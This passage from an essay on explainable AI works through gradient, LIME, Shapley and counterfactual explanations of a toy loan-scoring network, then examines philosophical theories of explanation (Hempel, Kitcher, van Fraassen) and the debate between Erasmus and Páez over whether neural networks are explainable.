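For the refused applicant, x1 = 4 and x2 = 3.5. Both hidden neurons are active, so the score near that point is x1 − 3·x2 + 6, and its gradient is (1, −3). An extra €1,000 of income would raise his score by 0.1, and an extra €1,000 of debt would lower it by 0.3. For a photograph, the same calculation gives a number for every pixel, which researchers display as a heatmap called a saliency map.

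The explanandum here is how the score responds to tiny changes around this applicant. Offering the gradient as an explanation of the refusal assumes that explaining an output means saying what it is sensitive to. The gradient is exact, because computing it doesn't require approximating the network, but it holds only locally. It correctly predicts that paying off €5,000 of debt would raise the score to 1, an approval. For paying off €10,000, it predicts a score of 2.5, but the network would give 1.5 because debt below €30,000 counts less. Lipton warns that changing even one pixel in a picture may produce a very different saliency map.

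The gradient can also be zero. Someone with €20,000 of income and €25,000 of debt scores 0 and is refused. The gradient at that point is (0, 0), so a small change in either number would not change the score. It would be strange to conclude that neither income nor debt explains the refusal.

A method called Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a reference input r and averaging the gradient along the straight line from r to x:

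attribution of feature i = (xi − ri) × average of ∂f/∂xi along the line

The reference here is an applicant with x1 = 5 and x2 = 2, who scores 3. On the path from her to the refused applicant, income falls by 1 and its rate is always 1, so its attribution is −1. Debt rises by 1.5, and its rate is −1 for the first two thirds of the path and −3 for the last third. The average rate is −5/3, so debt's attribution is −2.5. The two attributions add up to −3.5, the difference between the scores. The explanandum is now why he scored 3.5 points less than she did, and the attributions would change with the choice of reference.

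### Local surrogates

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", treats the network as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model to the complex one in the region around a single prediction. The program generates variants of the input, for instance by leaving words out of a text, and runs each through the network. It then looks for the simple model g that best reproduces the results:

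explanation of f at x = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, πx) = Σ πx(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², summed over the variants z

G is the set of models that count as simple, such as weighted sums of a few features. L measures infidelity as the squared difference between the network's output and the surrogate's, weighted by πx(z) so that variants close to x count for more. Ω(g) penalizes complexity and can, for example, rule out any g with more than K features.

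Both terms affect what the applicant hears. Suppose all the variants are so close to him that income stays above debt and debt stays above €30,000. The network is exactly linear there, so the best weighted sum is x1 − 3·x2 + 6, and LIME gives the same weights as the gradient. Now suppose we allow only one feature, and income and debt vary independently and by similar amounts. Debt then accounts for nine tenths of the variance in the score (3² out of 3² + 1²), so the surrogate will keep debt and drop income, and the applicant will not hear that his income mattered.

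The size of the neighbourhood also matters. With income held at €40,000, the network's scores for debts of €25,000, €35,000 and €45,000 are 1.5, −0.5 and −3. With equal weights, the best-fitting straight line for these three points falls by 2.25 for every €10,000 of debt. At this income, the network's score falls by 1, 3 or 2 per €10,000, depending on the amount of debt, but never by 2.25. The line also gives the applicant a score of about −0.67, while his actual score is −0.5.

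So the explanandum is the network's behaviour over a region that somebody has chosen, and the method treats an explanation as a simple imitation that is accurate enough within that region. It works for any model whose outputs one can obtain, including a commercial one whose weights are secret. But g is a different model from f, so if g is wrong somewhere nearby, the explanation is wrong there too.

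### Shapley attributions

Shapley values come from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the 1950s as a way to divide a payout among players who had earned it together. For a network, the features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the output and a reference output. One replaces the reference applicant's values with the refused applicant's, one feature at a time, and records how the score changes. Since the order may matter, one averages over all orders. There are four combinations:

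| Income | Debt | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €50,000 (reference) | €20,000 (reference) | 3 |
| €40,000 (applicant) | €20,000 (reference) | 2 |
| €50,000 (reference) | €35,000 (applicant) | 0.5 |
| €40,000 (applicant) | €35,000 (applicant) | −0.5 |

In general, the attribution of feature i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always one half:

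- income: ½ (2 − 3) + ½ (−0.5 − 0.5) = −1
- debt: ½ (0.5 − 3) + ½ (−0.5 − 2) = −2.5

As with Integrated Gradients, the explanandum is the 3.5-point gap between two applicants. The method assumes that an explanation divides this gap into shares, one per feature, that add up to the whole. Given that assumption, the argument for Shapley's rule is strong. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that distributes the whole payout, gives equal shares to players who contribute equally, gives nothing to a player who never makes a difference, and adds up correctly when two games are combined. But the proof doesn't show that an explanation should consist of shares. If a score drops only when two features change together, the rule assigns half the drop to each, which hides the fact that neither change alone would have lowered the score.

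The calculation also takes a lot of computation when there are many features. Twenty features have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, so a popular method called SHAP usually estimates the values by sampling or by using the structure of the model.

For this applicant the order made no difference, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agreed, but the two methods can disagree. Another applicant, with an income of €20,000 and debts of €35,000, scores −1. The gradient at that point is (0, −2), so only debt seems to matter. With the same reference as before, Integrated Gradients attributes −2 to each feature, while the Shapley attributions are −2.25 for income and −1.75 for debt, so income matters more. All three results are correctly calculated. A small raise doesn't change the score while debts exceed income, but low income is still a large part of why this person scores 4 points less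 than the reference applicant.

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, argue that small technical changes to a method can bring in a different view of what an explanation is. On their reading, using plain gradients assumes that a complete explanation exists and that calculus can extract it. LIME offers a view from a limited standpoint, and with Integrated Gradients an input has an explanation only relative to another input. They label these positions philosophically, from "logical positivist" for gradients to "postmodern" for Integrated Gradients. The labels seem a stretch for researchers who were mostly trying to produce usable heatmaps, but the loan example supports the main argument.

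### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues still treat gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients as the influential methods, although all four date from 2013 to 2017. They also include Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from a network's internal activations, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers until each pixel has a share of it. Researchers selected these methods, so the list doesn't show how many companies use each one.

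A smaller line of work replaces approximation with proof. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo describe abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of facts about the input that suffice for the output. The explanation for the refused applicant must include both his income and his debts, because he could have been approved with a higher income or lower debts. For somebody who earns €5,000, income alone is enough, because the score can't reach 1 whatever the debts are. These explanations carry a guarantee that LIME lacks, but finding one for a large network can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

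Feature attributions suit language models less well, because these models produce text one token at a time and each token depends on all the text before it. Many researchers who study language models instead look for internal features and circuits, or prompt the model to explain its output in words.

### How researchers score an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide tests of explanations into three kinds. Researchers can give explanations to experts doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, give them to lay people doing a simplified task, or compute a formal measure without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the third kind most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of model. Gunning and Aha are stricter and hold that researchers must assess explanations by how well they help users.

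In a common test, participants see an input and an explanation and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In a variant, they name a change to the input that would produce a different output. Turek reports that radiologists who saw explanatory examples were better at predicting a program's diagnosis of a collapsed lung than at predicting the condition itself. This suggests that they were not simply making their own diagnosis and assuming the program's would match.

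Such guessing can be quite accurate. If a network is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, a person is right on 90% and their errors are independent, the person's answers will match the network's 86% of the time without any explanation. DARPA's evaluations therefore included conditions with no explanations or only partial ones. Even a real improvement shows only that people learned to predict the network, which they can do without understanding it, as one can predict a storm from a barometer without knowing what causes it.

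Deletion tests need no participants. The tester removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. If the ranking is right, the output should change a lot. But the result depends on what the tester counts as removal. Setting the applicant's income to zero lowers his score by 0.5, but setting it to the reference value of €50,000 raises his score by 1. In a photograph, the tester might paint over a patch in grey, and the network may then react to the grey patch, a kind of input that wasn't in its training data. A deletion test also doesn't measure whether anyone understands the explanation.

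Researchers have often relied on plausibility instead, showing readers heatmaps that look sensible. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues find that the original experiments for layer-wise relevance propagation mostly demonstrated visual quality this way. They also discuss HINT, a method that uses human annotations to train a network so that its explanations highlight the parts of a picture that people consider important.

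Asking experts whether an explanation is plausible can expose a bad model, but it is a poor test of the explanation. The heatmaps for the COVID-19 networks highlighted markers at the edge of the X-ray. A radiologist would have found these heatmaps implausible, but they correctly showed what the networks were using. A heatmap confined to the lungs would have looked more plausible while leaving out the shortcut. Lipton warned early on that optimising explanations to satisfy people may produce explanations that are convincing but misleading.

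Turek summarises studies of whether explanations help people do their jobs, with 12,700 participants, about 1,900 of them supervised. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but they performed better only if the task was hard enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of interpreting it could make them do worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. This is probably the most relevant evidence for someone deciding whether to install such a system. It is weaker evidence about the explanations themselves, since users might catch more errors simply because an extra screen made them slow down and look again.

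## Is a complete record of the calculation an explanation?

Gradients, LIME and Shapley values all leave out most of what a network does to an input. A lender could instead disclose the weights, the applicant's data and the result of each step. This record would be faithful to the calculation, but nobody could understand it all if the network were large. Under one well-known philosophical theory, it would still be an explanation.

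### Explanation as deduction

The theory is Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological (DN) model, with which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the modern discussion really begins. "Nomological" comes from the Greek word for law. On this model an explanation is a deductive argument from general laws and particular facts to the explanandum:

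L1, L2, …, Lr (laws) + C1, C2, …, Ck (particular facts) → E (explanandum)

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The statement being explained must follow logically from the premises, and it must not follow without the laws. The premises must be testable, at least in principle, and they must be true. They chose truth over the weaker condition that the evidence strongly supports the premises, because under that condition an explanation could be correct in one century and stop being correct in the next, when new evidence came in. We would normally say that such an explanation had been wrong all along.

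Everyday explanations rarely meet this standard. The statement "the car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" contains no law, and nobody could have derived the accident from it. Hempel and Oppenheim treat such explanations as incomplete. A refusal letter that says "your debts are too high" is incomplete in the same way, because the refusal doesn't follow from that reason alone.

Some laws hold only in a certain percentage of cases. For these, Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, developed the inductive-statistical (IS) model:

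p(G | F) = r, and this case is F → this case is G, with support r

*Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (Hempel, 1965) gives the example of a patient who recovers from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin. Most patients with such infections recover if they take it, so we could have expected this one to recover. The model requires r, the probability of the outcome, to be high, so it excludes the earlier example of paresis, which most people with untreated syphilis never develop.

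### The flagpole and the hexed salt

A flagpole 10 metres high casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees. We can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this seems to explain why the shadow is that long. But we can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. That argument meets all four conditions too, even though the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high.

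In the other standard counterexample, from Henry Kyburg, somebody casts a spell on a spoonful of table salt and puts it in water, where it dissolves. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so the result follows from a true generalisation and the facts of the case. But salt dissolves just as well without a spell. In Wesley Salmon's version, a man regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant.

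The flagpole example shows that a valid deduction can run in the wrong direction, from effect to cause, and the salt example shows that it can include an irrelevant fact. Many philosophers have concluded that an explanation has to name causes or the parts of a mechanism.

### The argument that networks are already explainable

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, think that XAI researchers have needlessly devised their own notions of explanation when existing ones would do. They apply the DN, IS, causal and mechanistic models of explanation directly to neural networks. They argue that, under all four models, making an explanation more complex does not make the thing it explains less explainable. They call this the indefeasibility thesis.

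The DN model's four conditions do not limit the number of premises in an explanation. Suppose a steel ball moves across a table because someone has brought a magnet near it and magnets attract ferrous metals. We can replace that law with several more detailed ones that jointly entail it, and add premises about friction and the distance of the magnet. The explanation becomes longer and harder to follow, but the conclusion still follows from true laws and facts.

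Erasmus and colleagues treat the hexed salt example similarly. They argue that adding a remark about spells to the ordinary explanation makes it worse, but it remains an explanation. It would stop being one only if the ordinary law were replaced with "all and only hexed salt dissolves", which is false.

Their main example is a network that rates the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer, from mammograms. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built it on ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers. Their data came from 58,894 mammograms of 39,272 women, with 41,479 images used for training and 8,977 for testing. On the test images, the network agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time when choosing among four categories and 87% when classifying images only as "dense" or "not dense". In later use at the hospital, the figures were 90% and 94%.

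To explain why the network put a particular image in a particular category, Erasmus and colleagues would list all the weights and connections, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the most probable category wins. The category then follows by arithmetic. (They also include the output itself among the premises, presumably by a slip, since the explanandum would then follow without any laws.)

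Nobody could print that derivation here, but the loan network's fits in a few lines. Written out with every weight and bias, including the zeros, it has these laws:

- L1: h1 = max(0, 1·x1 + (−1)·x2 + 0)
- L2: h2 = max(0, 0·x1 + 1·x2 + (−3))
- L3: score = 1·h1 + (−2)·h2 + 0
- L4: the lender approves a loan if, and only if, the score is at least 1

and these facts about the refused applicant:

- C1: x1 = 4
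- C2: x2 = 3.5

L1, C1 and C2 give h1 = max(0, 4 − 3.5) = 0.5. L2 and C2 give h2 = max(0, 3.5 − 3) = 0.5. By L3 the score is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. This is less than 1, so by L4 the lender refuses.

The loan network has nine weights and biases. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million, and it does roughly 1.8 billion multiplications to process one picture of ordinary size. On the DN model, this difference in size doesn't affect whether the calculation is an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues admit that it does affect understanding. They point out that, on most current theories, understanding something requires having an explanation of it and also meeting some further condition, such as grasping the explanation. If so, a person who fails to understand the mammogram network may have an explanation but not grasp it. Where there is a trade-off with accuracy, then, we lose understanding but still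 have the explanation.

### Trouble with the old counterexamples

The argument has the same weaknesses as the DN model. In the loan network, we can deduce the applicant's income from his score of −0.5 and his debt of 3.5. L2 gives h2 = 0.5, L3 then gives h1 = 0.5, and by L1 his income must be 4, or €40,000. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but, as in the flagpole example, the conclusion isn't explained by the premises, because his score isn't the reason he earns €40,000. Requiring the premises to come earlier in the calculation than the conclusion would rule out this backward derivation. That is a sensible repair, but it brings in an idea about causes that the DN model was meant to avoid.

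Erasmus and colleagues also write that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in the way that a spell is. This seems too generous. For an applicant with debts of €15,000, h2 is 0, so the weight of −2 in L3 has no effect on the score. The same happens in any network that uses ReLU. For a given input, many neurons output zero, and the weights on their outgoing connections contribute nothing to the result. A complete record lists these weights alongside the ones that mattered. The deduction is still valid, but someone who asked why the applicant was refused would have to work out which weights were relevant.

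The indefeasibility thesis is also less secure for statistical explanations. If we learn that the patient on penicillin was infected with a resistant strain, his recovery, which had been probable, becomes improbable. Erasmus and colleagues accept that extra facts can change the probability in this way, but they hold that we still have an explanation, though a less successful one. By Hempel's standard, which requires high probability, we no longer have one. The thesis works so well for the DN model because extra premises can never make a valid deduction invalid.

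Statistical explanation matters for language models because they usually pick each word randomly from a list of candidates, according to calculated probabilities. If the record includes the random numbers, we can still deduce the text. Without them, we can deduce only how probable each word was, and on the IS model an improbable word has no explanation, even if we know everything else about the calculation.

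### Are the weights laws, and can anyone know them?

Páez gives the most detailed reply in *Axe the X in XAI*, and thinks the claim that networks are explainable is either trivial or false. The claim is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, because every event has an explanation in that sense. If an explanation has to be a true text that somebody can provide, Páez thinks the claim is false. Erasmus and colleagues say they mean texts, so the dispute is about whether a true text of the right form is available.

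Páez denies that a complete record of the calculation has the right form to be an explanation. Hempel required laws to be general and ruled out any statement that only lists facts about particular cases. Páez argues that a description of a trained network is such a list, because it gives the value of each weight (1 for one, −2 for another, and so on) and describes a custom-made artefact with a single purpose.

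Hempel and Oppenheim's examples give some help in judging this. "Every apple in this basket is red" is true and general in form, but they would not use it to explain why one of the apples is red. They do accept a true statement about how bodies fall on the moon as a law, although it concerns a single object, because it derives from more fundamental laws. The loan formulas are somewhat like the statement about the moon, since they cover people who have never applied and we can use them to work out what an applicant's score would have been with smaller debts. We can't use the sentence about the basket to work out what colour another apple would have been. But deriving the loan formulas from physics requires a great many facts about a particular computer and the numbers stored in it, while for the moon we need little more than its mass and radius. It is hard to draw a line between derivative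 laws and mere descriptions.

Erasmus and colleagues don't have to settle this, because they could move the weights from the laws to the particular facts. The general premise would then be the rule for calculating an activation, which holds for every neuron of this kind in any network. The nine weights and biases would join the applicant's income and debts among the C's, and the score of −0.5 would still follow. Hempel and Oppenheim allow definitional truths among the laws, as long as the laws taken together have factual content, so the rule could be included even if it is part of the definition of a neural network and not a law of nature. The argument would need one more premise to supply the factual content, the weak but commonly assumed law that a computer in working order carries out the steps of its program.

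Páez is also not quite consistent about generality. Earlier in the chapter he argues that the four models cannot give global explanations, because they explain single facts, whereas a trained network covers infinitely many input-output pairs and is in this respect "akin to a law of nature". Later, however, he finds "nothing general" in a trained network.

His next objection is that, even when we have all the weights, we can't make sense of the connection between the features of the input and the parameters of the network. This is true of large networks, but the deduction doesn't need that connection, because it goes from pixel values to a category without mentioning tissue. The objection therefore seems to be about understanding, and on that point Erasmus and colleagues agree with him.

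The objection has more force if we change what we want explained. A radiologist may want to know why the network responds to dense tissue, but the term "dense tissue" does not appear in the weights or the pixel values. To derive anything about dense tissue, we would need further premises about which patterns of pixels and activations correspond to it, and the record of the calculation does not contain them.

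Finally, Páez argues that we can never know whether such a text is true, because we can't find out which weights the network has. He appeals to a textbook definition of model identifiability, on which a model is identifiable if a large enough training set can rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks usually fail this test. If we swap h1 and h2 in the loan network, together with their weights, the list of parameters changes but the outputs stay exactly the same. Since many such networks could have produced a given output, Páez concludes that nobody can verify which one did, and that the true description is "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

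This doesn't follow. Identifiability concerns what one can infer about the parameters from data. The lender doesn't have to infer them, because they are stored in a file that the program reads to score applicants. Anyone with access to the file can check whether the weight on h2 is −2, and can have the program print each activation. The people who run a network therefore have direct access to its hidden layers, which Páez denies, and research that explains networks by their internal parts depends on that access.

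The point holds for outsiders. An applicant who has only a refusal letter can't work out the weights, and neither can a company that pays to use somebody else's model and sees only its outputs. It also holds for a lender who has replaced last year's network and deleted the old file. These people can't check a derivation even if they are given one. But their problem is secrecy or bad record-keeping, and publishing or keeping the file would solve it.

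Páez has a stronger objection to the use of the IS model. Hempel meant it to explain individual events, but Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain a network's accuracy, with details of the training process as the statistical laws and the nature of the training data as the facts. Páez objects that they never show how such details could amount to laws. The mammogram example supports him, since the developers had to measure the 87% figure rather than derive it from the training procedure. If we instead use the measured accuracy as the law, and explain why the network called an image dense by saying that it usually gets dense images right, we only repeat that the network is reliable.

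### Deriving much from little

Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a footnote that they could not say what it takes to explain a law. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from Kepler's laws combined with Boyle's law about gases, but nobody would accept that derivation as an explanation of them. Deriving them from Newton's laws explains them much better, apparently because Newton's laws also cover tides, cannonballs and much else.

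Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, develops a theory of explanation called unificationism. On his view, science explains by using the same patterns of argument again and again to derive descriptions of many different things. A pattern consists of sentences with blanks, instructions for filling the blanks, and a note of which sentences are premises and which follow from them. Newton's second law, for instance, has blanks for force, mass and acceleration. A set of patterns unifies well if it yields many conclusions from few patterns and the patterns are stringent, meaning that their instructions strictly limit what can fill the blanks. "All A are B; this is A; so this is B" applies to almost any subject, but it isn't stringent, because almost any words can go in the blanks.

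Kitcher can therefore answer both counterexamples. If we use a pattern for hexed salt, we need a second pattern for ordinary salt, whereas one pattern for all salt covers both. We also need a pattern that derives the size of objects from how people made them or how they grew, because objects have a size even in the dark, when they cast no shadow. That pattern already covers the flagpole, so deriving its height from its shadow would add a pattern but no new conclusions.

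If explaining means deriving much from little, complexity can defeat an explanation. In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya uses this point to argue against the indefeasibility thesis. He accepts that the thesis is true on the four models of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues discuss, but argues that it is false on Kitcher's unificationist model. The mammogram network passes the test of stringency, because only numbers that represent pixels may go in the blanks. It fails the other two tests, because it classifies only images of breast tissue and each of its many weights counts as a separate premise. Prasetya rightly regards joining the weights into a single long premise as cheating. He concludes that the network is not explainable in the unificationist sense unless somebody finds a small set of principles from which the weights follow.

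Much depends on how we count patterns. An astronomer who applies Newton's laws to thousands of asteroids needs thousands of masses and positions, but we count these as values to fill into a pattern, not as additional patterns. We can treat weights the same way. The mammogram network then uses one main pattern, "activation = f(weighted sum + bias)", and fills it in repeatedly with different values. Image networks, language models and the loan network would all share this pattern, so it would apply to much more than breast tissue.

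But this makes the pattern much less stringent. With enough neurons and suitable weights, a network can imitate almost any relation between inputs and outputs, so the pattern rules out very little until we specify the weights. Newton's laws rule out much more, because the masses, positions and velocities of the planets today determine where they will be next year. So Prasetya's conclusion may still be right, but he would have to defend it using the one test he thinks the network passes.

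In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) concede that a long description of one network may add many premises and help explain only that network's outputs. They reply that a derivation from a less unifying set of patterns is still an explanation, though a less impressive one. They also hold that unificationism applies to whole theories and doesn't determine whether a single argument is an explanation. And they see plenty of unification in AI research, since gradient descent works for many different networks and researchers have used the ResNet-18 design both to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and to rate mammograms.

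A unificationist who accepts the claim about less unifying derivations loses Kitcher's answer to the cases his theory was supposed to handle. Kitcher excludes the hexed salt because its pattern does not belong to the set that unifies our beliefs *best*. If any set that unifies them to some extent is enough, the derivations that use the spell and the shadow count as explanations again. Erasmus and Brunet can accept this, because they already count an explanation that mentions the spell as a bad explanation. The examples from AI research are better evidence that the field has unifying methods than that it can explain a given output. The networks that sort photographs and rate mammograms share a design but have different weights, and we can't tell from the design alone why one mammogram was rated "dense".

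### What "explainable" requires

Prasetya ends by suggesting that we ask in what sense AI systems are explainable, rather than whether they are, and Erasmus and Brunet agree. Páez and his opponents also disagree less than they seem to. Nobody in this debate thinks that a doctor will understand the mammogram network by reading its weights, and they all want methods that would help. They disagree about whether "explainable" means that an explanation exists or that somebody can give one and use it.

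Some philosophers hold that explanations are things in the world, such as the actual causes of an event, whether or not anyone has described them. On this view, every network automatically has an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reject the view as irrelevant because people who call for explainable AI are asking for something else. Erasmus and colleagues require a true text in which the output follows from the premises, but they don't require a reader who can follow it. Páez does want the text to be useful to somebody. Since he thinks a true one is unavailable for opaque networks, he would replace the term "explainable AI" with "understandable AI".

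The choice makes no practical difference to the refused applicant, who can check the derivation of his −0.5 in a minute, but it makes a large difference for a mammogram, because nobody could check a billion or more multiplications by hand. If a rule simply required lenders to explain their refusals, a lender could satisfy it, in Erasmus and colleagues' sense of "explain", by sending each applicant a file of 11 million weights along with the applicant's own data.

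The applicant could use the file to run the network on a computer, trying smaller debts until one led to an approval. But he would have to run it again for each amount, just as he might keep asking a clerk at the bank. With the loan network's three formulas, he can work out for himself how small the debt must be and see why that amount would be approved.

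## Does an explanation have to suit the person who asks?

None of Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions mentions the person who wants the explanation. Bas van Fraassen brought that person in with *The Scientific Image* (1980). On his account an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts:

question = (topic, contrast class, relevance relation)

The topic is a statement the asker takes to be true, such as "the lender refused this applicant". The contrast class contains the topic and the alternatives the asker has in mind. The relevance relation fixes what kind of fact counts as a reason. An answer has the form "the topic, in contrast to the rest of the class, because A". It presupposes that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. The statement A must be true and bear the relevance relation to the topic and its contrast class.

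So the same question can have different meanings. The applicant may be asking why the bank refused him rather than approving him, why it refused him rather than offering a smaller loan, or why it refused him rather than his neighbour. He will probably accept only facts about his finances as reasons, while a developer might want to know the activation of h2.

Van Fraassen holds that a shadow can even explain the height of the pole, depending on the question. In his story, a man builds a tower just high enough for its shadow to cover a certain terrace at sunset. Someone who asks why the tower is that high wants to know the builder's purpose, so the right answer cites the shadow.

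Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on the relevance relation. If any relation will do, the positions of the planets at the applicant's birth explain why he was refused, as long as the person asking counts astrological influence as relevant. This seems a serious gap, because an account that lets the asker choose the question still needs a separate standard for which answers are good.

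### Facts and foils

The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) proposed a stricter condition. He called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. To explain why the fact occurred rather than the foil, an explanation must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the case where the foil did not occur. Suppose Jones has paresis and Smith doesn't, and only Jones had syphilis. The syphilis then explains why Jones rather than Smith has paresis, however improbable paresis was. If Smith had also had syphilis, it would not explain why only Jones has paresis.

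Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this idea to computer scientists. He surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another, because he thought XAI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the alternative unstated. They rarely want a complete list of causes, and instead pick one or two, with some bias. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. They also explain things as part of a conversation, and fit what they say to what they think the listener already believes.

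Miller's running example is a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If someone asks why it called a picture a spider rather than a beetle, the number of legs is enough of an answer, since spiders have eight and beetles six. The lack of a stinger doesn't answer the question, because beetles have none either, but it would be a good answer if the person had asked about a bee instead of a beetle as the foil. A contrastive answer can therefore be short and still complete, and the explainer can tell from the foil which part of the model the person finds puzzling.

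Some of the evidence is indirect. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants wore eye-tracking equipment while they judged whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate. Their eyes followed the path the second ball would have taken without the collision. This shows people imagining what would have happened without a cause, which Miller notes is different from contrasting one outcome with another. He also reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that every question has a foil. They hold that people can ask plain questions, typically out of curiosity, and turn to contrasts when something surprises them. Someone who expected a loan and didn't get it would presumably ask a contrastive question.

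### The nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the contrast into a method. A counterfactual explanation states that the model returned a certain score because some variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and the rest had stayed the same. The refused applicant could receive either of these:

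- If your debts had been €30,000, the lender would have approved the loan.
- If your income had been €55,000, the lender would have approved the loan.

Both are correct. With x2 = 3 the score is (4 − 3) − 0 = 1, and with x1 = 5.5 it is (5.5 − 3.5) − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

To find such statements for a large network, a program searches for an input x′ that is close to the actual input x and gets the desired score y′:

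minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The search is much like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. In practice, the program solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to y′. If distance is the sum of the changes in income and debt, in tens of thousands of euros, then with λ = 1 the search gives debts of about €30,560 and a score of 0.83, which is still a refusal. With λ = 100, it gives debts within €6 of €30,000.

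The distance function decides which counterfactual the applicant hears. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much it varies among the people in the data. Reaching a score of 1 takes €5,000 less debt or €15,000 more income. If incomes and debts vary equally, the debt is the smaller change. But if the typical deviation is €20,000 for incomes and €5,000 for debts, the distances are 0.75 for income and 1 for debt, so the nearest approval is now the one with the higher income. Had we used the sum of squared changes, without any weighting, the answer would have been to earn €1,500 more and owe €4,500 less. Squared distances favour many small changes, whereas absolute ones tend to leave most features alone, which makes the result easier to put in a sentence.

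A badly chosen distance can also produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data known to produce models biased against black students. They then asked what each student would have needed to get an average predicted score. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With unweighted squared distances, and race restricted to the two values in the data, the student would have needed to be white, with a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9. With the weighted absolute distance, the student would have needed to be white, with an exam score of 33.5 and the same grades. For another student, the unweighted distance gave a grade average of −1.6.

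A student can't act on a counterfactual that changes their race to white, but it shows that the prediction depended on race. Race may still have mattered even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual shows only some of the things an output depends on.

The method has a different problem with photographs. People often can't tell the original picture from the nearest one that gets another label, because tiny changes to many pixels can be enough to mislead a network. Wachter and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals can't be relied on as explanations of image classifiers until researchers can describe what makes an image realistic.

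Even for tables of data, keeping "all other variables" constant is a strong assumption. Suppose the applicant borrows €10,000 for a course that raises his income to €55,000. His debts are now €45,000, and his score falls to −2. The statement he received was true of the network, but acting on it lowered his score. Wachter and colleagues defend the assumption partly by saying that such statements also help people check their records for mistakes. If the lender had mistyped the income, correcting it would leave the debt unchanged. They add that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to lay people, which is true but doesn't help an applicant who wanted advice.

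Páez's more basic objection is that a counterfactual shows people how to change the output but not why it changes. He cites a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which participants who saw only counterfactuals were no better than participants given no explanation at identifying the decisive factor in a system's advice or at predicting its advice in new situations. Rules helped participants identify the decisive factor but not predict the advice. He also mentions a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations had included a user study. This is limited evidence either way, but it fits the loan example, where nobody could work out from "debts of €30,000 would have been enough" that the required income rises by €3,000 for every further €1,000 of debt.

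### Who chooses the foil?

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, the attribution methods that compare an input with a reference case, are contrastive too, although people rarely present them that way. In Van Bouwel and Weber's terms they answer a question about two objects: why does this applicant have a score of −0.5 while that one has a higher score? The reference applicant's outcome is the foil. If we change the reference, the explanation changes with it, even though the network and the refused applicant stay the same:

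| Reference applicant | Reference score | Attribution of income | Attribution of debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| income €50,000, debts €20,000 | 3 | −1 | −2.5 |
| income €60,000, debts €35,000 | 1.5 | −2 | 0 |
| income €40,000, debts €20,000 | 2 | 0 | −2.5 |

In the second row income gets the whole attribution of −2 and debt gets none. Peter Lipton's condition gives the same verdict, because both people owe €35,000 and a shared debt can't explain a difference between them. It would be wrong to read the zero as "debt played no part in the refusal". Smaller debts would have brought an approval, as the first counterfactual showed. (The two counterfactuals are reference cases as well, ones that a program found by searching for the nearest approval.)

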